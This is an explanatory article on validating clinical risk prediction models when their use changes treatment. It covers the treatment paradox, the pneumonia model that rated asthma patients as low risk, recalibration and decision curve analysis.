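# Validating clinical AI risk predictions when the predictions change treatment

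## What a risk prediction claims and how treatment disturbs its test

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded characteristics (age, blood pressure, laboratory results, earlier illnesses) to estimate the probability of a health outcome, such as death within 30 days or a heart attack within ten years. Many of these models are regression equations that a doctor can use on a website. Others are machine-learning models that run inside a hospital's electronic records and can trigger an alert automatically when the probability is high. Before a model goes into use, researchers should validate it by checking that it works for patients other than those whose data produced it. The standard check compares the predictions with what later happened, which is fair only if nobody changes the outcome in the meantime. But doctors treat patients to change their outcomes,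 and once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, the model becomes one of the reasons that outcomes change.

### From a probability to an action

A probability treats nobody until someone decides what to do at which level of risk. The usual device is a threshold policy, a rule that ties an action to a predicted risk above or below a set value. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, write it compactly. Let f(x) be the predicted risk of a patient with characteristics x, and λ the threshold. The policy π is then

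π(x) = 1 (treat) if f(x) > λ, and π(x) = 0 (do not treat) if f(x) ≤ λ.

The choice of λ is a medical question because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for choosing advanced over conservative surgery is 10%. At that risk, one woman in ten has cancer, so a surgeon who chooses advanced surgery accepts nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two).

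When a treatment is scarce or hard to bear, doctors may instead reserve it for patients with a good predicted outcome.

### The usual test

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as applying a model, exactly as its developers specified it, to a dataset not used to develop it, and then measuring how accurate the predictions were.

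Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks perfectly. The AUC depends only on this ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the validation data that Van Calster and colleagues used, and they point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

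Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, reveals that kind of error. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Researchers summarise calibration with the ratio of observed to expected events (1 is ideal) and, better, with a curve of observed against predicted risk.

Riley and colleagues work through an example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model was fitted to 2,188 patients, of whom 135 died, and tested on 38,642 others from the same study. The AUC was 0.81, and the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1. The calibration curve showed good agreement for predicted risks up to 15%, but above 20% the model predicted too many deaths. A small development sample can cause this pattern because it tends to make predictions too extreme. Doctors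 can also cause it by treating their sickest patients most intensively, and the curve alone cannot distinguish between the two causes.

### Risk under which treatment?

Let Y1 be the outcome a patient would have with a given treatment and Y0 the outcome the same patient would have without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. Every patient has both of these potential outcomes, but we observe only Y1 if the patient is treated and only Y0 if not. A patient with characteristics x therefore has at least two risks of death: P(Y1 = 1 | x), the risk with treatment, and P(Y0 = 1 | x), the untreated risk.

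Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of death without treatment and 20% with it, and a hospital treats three out of four of them, chosen without regard to anything else that affects survival. The hospital's records will show a death rate of 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%. A model fitted to those records will predict 25% and be well calibrated. So 40%, 20% and 25% are all correct answers to "What is this patient's risk?" unless the question specifies the treatment.

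Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, separate four things that a published risk can mean when some patients start a treatment after the prediction:

- the risk of the outcome whatever treatment follows;
- the risk of either the outcome or the treatment, whichever comes sooner;
- the risk of the outcome before treatment starts, such as death on the waiting list for a liver;
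- the risk if treatment never starts, which is the untreated risk.

They argue that only the untreated risk can inform a decision to start the treatment, because the others hold only while doctors keep treating as they did in the development data. Yet Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) note in *Invited Commentary* that a doctor who uses a model to decide whom to treat is implicitly reading its output as untreated risk, whatever the developers estimated.

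### Development data, validation data and live use

Treatment can get into the evidence at three points, and it does something different at each.

QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and British general practitioners use it when deciding on statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). Its development data, the records used to fit the model, came from people who were not taking statins at the start, but its developers did not account for statins begun later. Its estimates are therefore lower than the untreated risk, and a doctor who takes them for untreated risk will tend to treat too few people.

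A worse distortion, called confounding by intervention, arises when patients' own characteristics decided who got treatment. A characteristic can then look harmless, or even protective, because it brought better care. This is why one pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low risk. Adding treatment as a predictor does not reliably fix the problem. In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) used the PREDICT equations, which are based on data from over 400,000 patients in New Zealand, to predict the risk for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Her predicted five-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 11%, but it fell to 8% when they changed only the medication entry to "no". This is probably because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, both led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the risk, so the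 lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

When a model predicts untreated risk, effective treatment of high-risk patients in the validation data prevents the outcome and makes correct predictions look wrong. This is the treatment paradox. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) measured it by simulation in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*. They built models on untreated patients and tested them on 1,000 new ones, repeating this 10,000 times. When the new patients were also untreated, the AUC was 0.67 and the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.00. They then treated half the patients, favouring those at higher risk, with a drug that halved the odds of the outcome. The AUC fell to 0.63 and the ratio to 0.76, although the models predicted untreated risk as well as before. When the drug also worked better at higher risk, the figures were 0.59 and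 0.69. Giving the drug at random left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.66 but still lowered the ratio to 0.79, so measured calibration suffers even when doctors don't favour high-risk patients.

The two distortions can also mask each other. If the development and validation data come from hospitals with the same treatment habits, a model of risk under current care will pass validation easily, and rightly so. But the result doesn't show what would happen if those habits changed, which is usually the reason for having the model.

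The third point is live use, after a hospital switches the model on and its predictions start to prompt treatment. A prediction is self-defeating if its use changes care in a way that makes the predicted outcome less likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

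A self-fulfilling prediction changes care in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The patient goes without the machine and dies, and the prediction looks accurate. (Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can harm patients in this way and still discriminate well.)

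### An alert that saves 40 lives and looks worse for it

In an invented example of the self-defeating case, a hospital has 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 200 of them have a 40% risk of death and the other 800 have a 5% risk. A model predicts these untreated risks exactly. The hospital sets an alert threshold of 30%, so each of the 200 triggers an alert, and each alert leads to a treatment that halves the risk of death.

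| Group | Predicted risk | Deaths without the alert | Deaths with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged patients | 40% | 80 | 40 |
| 800 other patients | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 80 |

The alert prevents 40 of the 120 deaths that would otherwise have occurred. A researcher then validates the model on the hospital's records. Among flagged patients, the predicted risk is 40% and the observed risk is 40 / 200 = 20%, so the model appears to overstate their risk by a factor of two. Across the whole hospital, the observed-to-expected ratio is 80 / 120, or 0.67.

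Discrimination drops as well. The AUC is the average score over all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A pair scores 1 if the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, one half if the two predictions were equal, and 0 otherwise.

- **Without the alert** there are 120 deaths and 880 survivors, which makes 105,600 pairs. In 80 × 760 = 60,800 of them a flagged patient died and an unflagged one survived. Another (80 × 120) + (40 × 760) = 40,000 are ties, worth 20,000. The AUC is 80,800 / 105,600, about 0.77.
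- **With the alert** there are 80 deaths and 920 survivors, which makes 73,600 pairs. Now 40 × 760 = 30,400 are in the right order, and (40 × 160) + (40 × 760) = 36,800 are ties, worth 18,400. The AUC is 48,800 / 73,600, about 0.66.

Some measures get worse, but the Brier score improves slightly, from 0.086 to 0.078, because fewer people die. The score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

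A hospital where the alert saves no lives would produce exactly the same records. Suppose the 200 flagged patients had an untreated risk of 20% all along, the model was wrong about them, and the treatment did nothing. There would again be 40 deaths among the flagged patients and 40 among the rest, an observed risk of 20% against a predicted 40%, and an AUC of 0.66. The alert saves 40 lives in the first hospital and none in the second, but the predictions and outcomes recorded after switch-on can't distinguish the two cases. That would require knowing Y0 for the flagged patients, which neither hospital observed because it treated all of them.

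### Performative prediction

This difficulty also arises outside medicine. In machine learning, the general term for predictions that change the outcomes they predict is "performative prediction", which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction*. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the adjective comes from the philosophy of language, where it applies to statements such as "I apologise", which perform an act rather than describe one.

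*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that a prediction can invalidate itself to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that an authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that made it wrong. Franco Modigliani and others replied in 1954 that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A threshold policy breaks that condition. In the invented hospital, any prediction above 30% for the flagged group leads to treatment and a true risk of 20%, while any prediction of 30% or less leads to no treatment and a true risk of 40%, so no prediction for this group can match the risk that results.

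Perdomo and colleagues formalized the problem. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the data that arise once the model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ) instead of on the old data. A model can have low performative risk without producing good results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses simple examples to show that predictions can match outcomes perfectly and explain none of the variation between people. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) raise an objection that matters more for a hospital. They object that the framework has no term for what happens when nobody deploys a model, so it cannot express the effect of deployment, which is the 40 lives in the invented example.

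### What a validation has to show

Researchers have responded with three views of what a validation must show. On the accuracy view, it must show good discrimination and calibration in the population where the model will be used, and developers must keep checking and recalibrating the model as care changes. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend non-causal models because these are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome given a patient's characteristics, not to establish what an intervention would do. They call the claim that such models are futile or harmful overstated. On the intervention view, which van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues set out, developers of a model that guides treatment must specify the treatment its predicted risk refers to, and a validation must show that the predictions agree with the outcomes patients would have under that treatment.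 This takes randomised data or assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. On the trial view, a validation must show that patients do better when clinicians have the model. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, call a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which groups of clinicians get access, the ultimate test. The views overlap a good deal in practice. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues recommend prediction under intervention where such a trial would be too costly or unethical, and van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues also want a trial at the end of the process.

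## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

The asthma example comes from a 1990s project at the University of Pittsburgh, in which doctors and computer scientists tried to make pneumonia care cheaper. Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as home care, and the team wanted a model that would identify as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home. A low predicted risk of death would count in favour of sending a patient home. The treatment was therefore hospital care, and the untreated risk was the risk of dying if cared for at home.

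### Data from hospital patients only

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the data, which came from the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Of these, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The team chose 9,847 patients at random to fit the models and kept the other 4,352 for testing. The 46 or 47 variables available to the models included age, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and other illnesses such as asthma, but not admission to intensive care.

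Ambrosino and colleagues used a program that searches the data for if-then rules. One rule classed patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients the rules classed as low risk. The researchers came close to this by making the program count a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. The resulting rules classed 1,521 of the test patients (about 35%) as low risk, and 15 of these patients died.

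That is a good result on the usual test, but Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that it came entirely from hospital patients. Using the rules to send patients home would mean assuming that low-risk inpatients would do no worse at home. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore labelled the rules' two answers "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "outpatient therapy" and "admit".

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model on the same patients. Among the 30% or so of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other over the whole range the researchers examined, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer any of them.

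In 1997, Cooper and colleagues repeated the warning about inpatients and considered how to address it. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but they judged it unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. They suggested randomising clinicians instead, giving the model to only some of them, and then comparing deaths, serious illness and the number of patients treated at home. They wanted any such model to be carefully validated, preferably in randomised trials, before doctors relied on it.

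### The rule and the decision to drop the neural networks

Neither paper reports the asthma rule. The fullest account is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues; Rich Caruana had worked on the project's neural networks. They write that on one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. They attribute this to hospitals usually admitting such patients directly to intensive care, where the care was good enough to bring their death rate below average.

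The neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but the team decided not to use them on patients. If the rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks almost certainly did too, and nobody could inspect a network to see what else it had learned. The team reasoned that pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network would recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but as a single negative coefficient that anyone could find and change.

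On the 14,199 inpatients, the networks beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. The figures of 0.86 and 0.77 match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which covered a different group of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. The outcome was different too: death, a severe complication, or intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. Logistic regression scored 0.774 there when fitted to all 1,601 training patients but 0.829 when fitted to only 800, so part of the gap probably reflects a poor fit. The 2005 paper, with Caruana among its authors, recommends pursuing the most accurate model possible, presents a neural network as the best one, and does not mention the asthma rule.

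In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model to data from the same 14,199 inpatients. The model adds up separate contributions from each variable and from a few pairs of variables, and doctors can view each contribution as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the project had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but left the question for further investigation. They also saw a jump in risk at about age 86 and wondered whether doctors treat the very old differently. If doctors treat these patients less aggressively, the model overstates the risk they would face with more treatment.

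### A correct prediction that gives dangerous advice

Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 inpatients, every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, and these patients otherwise have the same mix of ages and severity as the rest.

| Group | Patients | Care received | Deaths in the records | Deaths if treated at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults with mild pneumonia | 300 | Ordinary ward | 6 (2%) | 6 (2%) |
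| Patients with asthma | 100 | Intensive care | 2 (2%) | 30 (30%) |
| Everyone else | 600 | Ordinary ward | 102 (17%) | 150 (25%) |

A model fitted to these records will give the first two groups a 2% risk. It will be well calibrated on new patients from the same hospitals, because about 2% of each group will die. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 5%, it will send home 400 people, a group in which 8 died in the records. At home, 36 of them would die, and all 28 extra deaths would be among the patients with asthma. The hospital can safely send home only the other group, even though both have the same predicted risk. A later check on inpatients would not reveal the mistake, because people who die at home never enter an inpatient database.

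The 2% prediction is not a mistake in itself. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, notes that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want this prediction, because it needs to know what will happen to these patients under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without that care.

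The 2005 results depend on how some patients treated in hospital would have done at home, which the data don't record. The neural network's predictions favoured home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and 5 of the 394 (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had a bad outcome, so the network seemed to do slightly better while recommending home treatment for more people. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that they would have done just as well at home. Working back from their figures, 3 of the 132 had a bad outcome even with hospital care, against 2 of the 262 whom the doctors sent home and the network would have sent home too. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they give some reason to doubt that the 132 were as safe to send home as the 262. To support their assumption,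 Cooper and colleagues cited a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which clinicians who received mortality predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming patients. The trial is good evidence for the approach, but it did not test this network.

### Four repairs

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair a model that has learned the asthma pattern. Each can make the model's advice safer, but none recovers the 30% in the invented table.

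**Deleting the feature.** In an additive model, a researcher can set the asthma term to zero, so that a patient with asthma gets the same prediction as a similar patient without it. In the example, these predictions average 12% for asthma patients, well short of 30%, and the third who are young with mild pneumonia still get 2% and go home. Refitting the model without the asthma variable can be worse, because other variables can pick up its effect. The Pittsburgh data included wheezing and a count of how many of ten chronic conditions, including asthma, a patient had. Caruana warned in 2017 that removing such variables does not solve the problem.

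Flipping the asthma weight from negative to positive, at the same size, does not correctly estimate a patient's risk at home, because the size of the weight reflects how well intensive care works. If a patient's other findings suggest a 12% risk and asthma lowers the prediction to 2%, the flipped weight raises it to 48%. If intensive care then improved so much that the original model gave 1%, the flipped weight would give 65%, although the risk at home would still be 30%. An expert can choose a more sensible positive weight, as Caruana and colleagues suggest, but that number is the expert's judgement, not an estimate from the data.

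Dropping asthma patients from the data used to fit the model keeps it from attributing the effect of asthma to wheezing or the count of conditions. But the model then has no information about asthma, so if doctors use it for asthma patients, it treats them as people without asthma, and its prediction is again about 12%. If doctors don't use it for asthma patients, this may be the safest of the repairs, but those patients get no prediction.

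Researchers can record every asthma patient in the training data as having died, to reflect the intensive care they needed. The model will then recommend admitting nearly all of them, but it will wrongly put their risk of death close to 100%. In the example, relabelling raises the death rate in the training data from 11% to 20.8%. The model may also greatly overestimate the risk for patients who wheeze but don't have asthma. Caruana and colleagues concede that this method conflates receiving intensive care with dying.

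All four repairs also depend on someone noticing the pattern first, and nobody noticed the patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease for two decades. Suppose an expert correctly guessed that the asthma risk was 30% and set the model to match. The model would then predict 30 deaths among the 100 asthma patients in the inpatient test data, where only 2 occurred, so the dangerous version would score better in the usual validation. To do better, researchers need outcomes from comparable asthma patients treated at home, or methods for estimating untreated risk, which rely on further assumptions.

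### Did intensive care really protect them?

The pattern in the data is well documented, since several kinds of model found it, but the explanation for it is not. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues stated the explanation as fact, without a count or a source. Caruana gave a more tentative account in 2017, in which the project's doctors, after thinking about the rule, said it was probably a true pattern because asthma patients were probably admitted at once, "or possibly even to the ICU". Caruana added that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. None of the project papers discussed here reports how many asthma patients went to intensive care. Hospital admission alone can't be the explanation, because all 14,199 patients had been admitted.

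Later studies of other patients give the intensive-care explanation mixed support at best. *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, an article on Consult QD, Cleveland Clinic's site for doctors, summarises an analysis of American hospital stays in 2012 for pneumonia, urinary infections and skin infections. The odds of death were 59% lower for the 23,386 patients with asthma than for the 203,603 without it, after adjustment for other differences. But their odds of going to intensive care were also 20% lower, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, though care may have changed since the 1980s.

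Patients with asthma may be less ill when they arrive at the hospital. If doctors regard asthma as dangerous, they will admit asthma patients with milder pneumonia, and those patients will die less often regardless of how the hospital treats them. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia*, researchers followed 4,079 pneumonia patients, 139 of whom had asthma. The patients with asthma were younger (57 on average, against 66) and had less severe pneumonia on arrival. Their death rate was similar to that of the other patients, so not every study finds lower mortality among patients with asthma.

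A third possibility is that asthma itself offers some biological protection. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients with severe sepsis*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied 2,469 patients who were all in intensive care, so differences in admission to intensive care could not explain any difference in deaths. Within 28 days, 27 of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died (21.6%), compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. The gap remained after adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses, but its size is very uncertain because so few patients had asthma. Huang and colleagues suggest that the immune activity behind asthma may also help the body fight infection.

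Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) shows a similar pattern. In *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019*, de Miguel-Diez, Lopez-Herranz and colleagues (2021) examined 500,833 pneumonia admissions. Among men matched on age and other illnesses, 10.7% of those with COPD died in hospital, compared with 14.4% of those without it. They suggest inhaled steroids, a different immune response and earlier admission as possible reasons, and note that other studies have found no difference or higher mortality with COPD.

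These explanations have different consequences for a patient whom a doctor might send home. If intensive care kept asthma patients alive, following the model's advice would have killed some of them. If their immune response or inhalers protected them, much of that protection would continue at home, and the low prediction might be roughly right. If they were less ill on arrival, whether the prediction was right depends on how well the other variables captured severity. The doctors' caution was still reasonable, since they considered asthma a serious risk and had no data on the alternative. The 2005 dataset recorded asthma, place of treatment and admission to intensive care, so the team could have at least roughly checked these explanations, but the 2005 paper does not report such a check.

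## The case for testing accuracy and recalibrating over time

The accuracy view starts from the claim that a model with the wrong risks will mislead whoever acts on them. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, imagine a heart attack model whose predictions are all 20 times too low. A patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 2% and go without preventive treatment. No randomised trial is needed to reject such a model.

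Accuracy is also easy to measure. Researchers need only the predictions and the outcomes, which hospitals mostly record already, and they can repeat the check every year in any hospital with enough patients. The usual rule of thumb is at least 100 to 200 patients who had the outcome or who did not, whichever group is smaller.

### Why one validation is not enough

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody can declare a model validated once and for all, because patients differ between places, hospitals measure things differently, and both the patients and the measurements change over time.

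Researchers used 24 cohorts from 16 countries to test a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19. The pooled AUC was 0.77, and the pooled ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65. But the ratio expected in a new setting ranged from 0.23 to 1.89, so the same model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur in one hospital and about half as many as occur in another.

A model's accuracy can also depend on how a hospital collects its data. One deep-learning model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other such characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on scanner type and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently learned a good deal about how the hospital handled patients with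 suspected fractures, and that knowledge may be useless at other hospitals.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate change over time with EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% in 2011, when 2.8% died. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have missed the worsening calibration. This is also a reason not to rely on trials alone, because a trial in 2001 would have tested EuroSCORE when it was much better calibrated than it was ten years later.

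Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation before a hospital starts using a model, and suggest monitoring and updating the model after that. But Swaminathan and colleagues point out that about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, and that validating a sepsis model separately at each one would cost too much. Small units would also take a long time to collect 100 events. The argument that validation is cheap therefore holds for large hospitals and pooled databases, but much less well for the rest.

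### Recalibration in two steps

Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its output. It works on the log-odds of the prediction, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so that the adjusted risk always stays between 0 and 1:

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old)

Here a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. A model that needs no adjustment has a = 0 and b = 1.

The first step fixes b at 1 and estimates the intercept, a, from local data, which moves every prediction in the same direction until the average matches the observed rate. When Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian tumour model ADNEX for their 2024 guide to performance measures, there were 23% more cancers than it predicted, and the intercept was 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would become 20%. For a woman with a predicted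 risk of 5%, recalibration alone would raise it to just under 11%, past the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

The second step also estimates the slope, b. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and applying it pulls high and low risks towards the middle. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right. The slope mattered more in *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, where the model predicts a couple's chance of a live birth over several cycles of IVF. The average prediction was already close, so the intercept moved only from −0.995 to −0.983 when it was updated, but estimating the slope shrank every coefficient by about a quarter.

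Neither step changes the order in which the model ranks patients, so neither can improve the AUC. To improve it, researchers have to re-estimate the individual coefficients, which is close to building a new model. In the IVF example, re-estimation changed the coefficient for ICSI (injecting a single sperm into the egg) from 0.216 to −0.006, which is practically no effect.

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every schedule of regular updating worked better than leaving the model unchanged. Refitting the model never did better than recalibrating it, and it often needed substantially more data to do as well.

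### The dispute over automatic recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues, in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, object to what they call reflexive recalibration, which means correcting a model mathematically without asking why it was off. The criticism comes from within the field, since co-author Andrew Vickers helped to invent the decision curves described below.

Their main example is a model of cancer recurrence that researchers develop at Hospital A and find to be miscalibrated at Hospital B, because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If most hospitals grade like B, the model recalibrated to B's data is the better one to publish, but if most grade like A, it is worse for most hospitals than the original. And if Hospital B is about to adopt A's grading, the original model is the better choice even there.

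Knowing why a predictor's effect differs between datasets can also save work. In one set of prostate cancer studies, a family history raised the predicted risk by different amounts in different datasets because research studies had recorded every affected relative, while doctors in ordinary practice noted only the striking cases. Developers can therefore choose the right version of the model for a new hospital based on how it records family history, without collecting new data there.

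Changes in treatment are one cause of calibration drift. A model of diabetes, heart and kidney disease, built on data from 1989 to 2005, overestimated risk in an Australian cohort followed from 2004 to 2012. Blood pressure drugs and statins had become more common in between. The model's evaluators adjusted its intercept, which is sensible for forecasting disease rates. It is a mistake for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin, because statin use has already lowered the adjusted estimate, as it has in QRISK3. The same correction is right for EuroSCORE, since a patient considering an operation wants to know the risk with today's surgery and aftercare. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the calibration curve can't show whether the correction suits the decision.

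The objection is even stronger when a hospital's use of the model has changed care, which none of their examples covers. In the invented hospital whose alert prevented 40 deaths, recalibrating on records from after the alert was switched on would lower the flagged patients' predicted risk from 40% to 20%. That is below the 30% alert threshold, so the alerts would stop.

The two sides are closer than the title *Against reflexive recalibration* suggests. Swaminathan and colleagues say they are not against recalibration as such, and concede that tracing causes takes expertise and data that researchers may not have. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2024 guide, describe miscalibration as often a sign that researchers need to understand the setting better. The two sides still disagree about what to do by default when nobody knows the cause. Updating before finding the cause seems fine for a model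 that only forecasts, but if a model decides who gets treatment, researchers should find the cause first, and scheduled updates without human review are hard to defend.

### Net benefit and decision curves

A well-calibrated model can still be useless if its predictions never change a decision. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, addresses this by scoring the decisions that follow from a threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the score to a trader's net profit. The income is true positives (patients above the threshold who have the disease or outcome) and the cost is false positives (patients above the threshold who don't). The threshold t sets the exchange rate between them:

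net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

The ADNEX validation included 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.44. To be useful, the model has to beat two strategies that don't need it. Giving nobody advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0, and giving it to everybody has a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894) × (1/9) = 0.43.

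The gap looks larger when expressed as operations. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women without cancer from that surgery but misses 20 women with cancer. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided. That leaves a net 116, or about 13 unnecessary operations avoided per 100 women. A decision curve repeats this calculation across all reasonable risk thresholds, here 5% to 40%, and ADNEX beat both simple strategies throughout that range.

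Net benefit also reveals errors that the AUC misses. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so the AUC could not show which model to use. Vickers and colleagues mention a prostate biopsy model that underestimated the risk of cancer and therefore had a lower net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk.

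The formula has no separate term for the effect of treatment because the threshold already accounts for it. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a side effect about as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. Treatment breaks even at a heart attack risk of 10%, because cutting that risk by a tenth lowers it by 1 percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

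This implies an assumption about patients at different levels of risk. Let k be the relative reduction in risk and h the harm per treated patient, counted in events, so that t = h / k. The total gain from treating everyone above the threshold is

k × TP − h × (TP + FP) = k × (1 − t) × [TP − FP × t / (1 − t)]

The part in square brackets equals net benefit times n. So net benefit is proportional to what patients gain only if k and h are the same at every level of risk.

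Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack and the rest have a 5% risk. A model flags the 200. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12 / 9 = 0.067. If the drug works equally well for everyone, it prevents 8 heart attacks among the 200 and causes 2 serious side effects. If the drug doesn't work in people whose disease is that advanced, it prevents no heart attacks and still causes the 2 side effects, but the model's net benefit is still 0.067.

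The relative reduction may differ between risk groups, particularly where the treatment does even a little harm, according to *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* sets out a version of net benefit that does not assume a constant relative reduction, but it requires data from a trial of the treatment. It takes the fall in the event rate among treated patients and subtracts the treatment rate, weighted by the treatment's harm.

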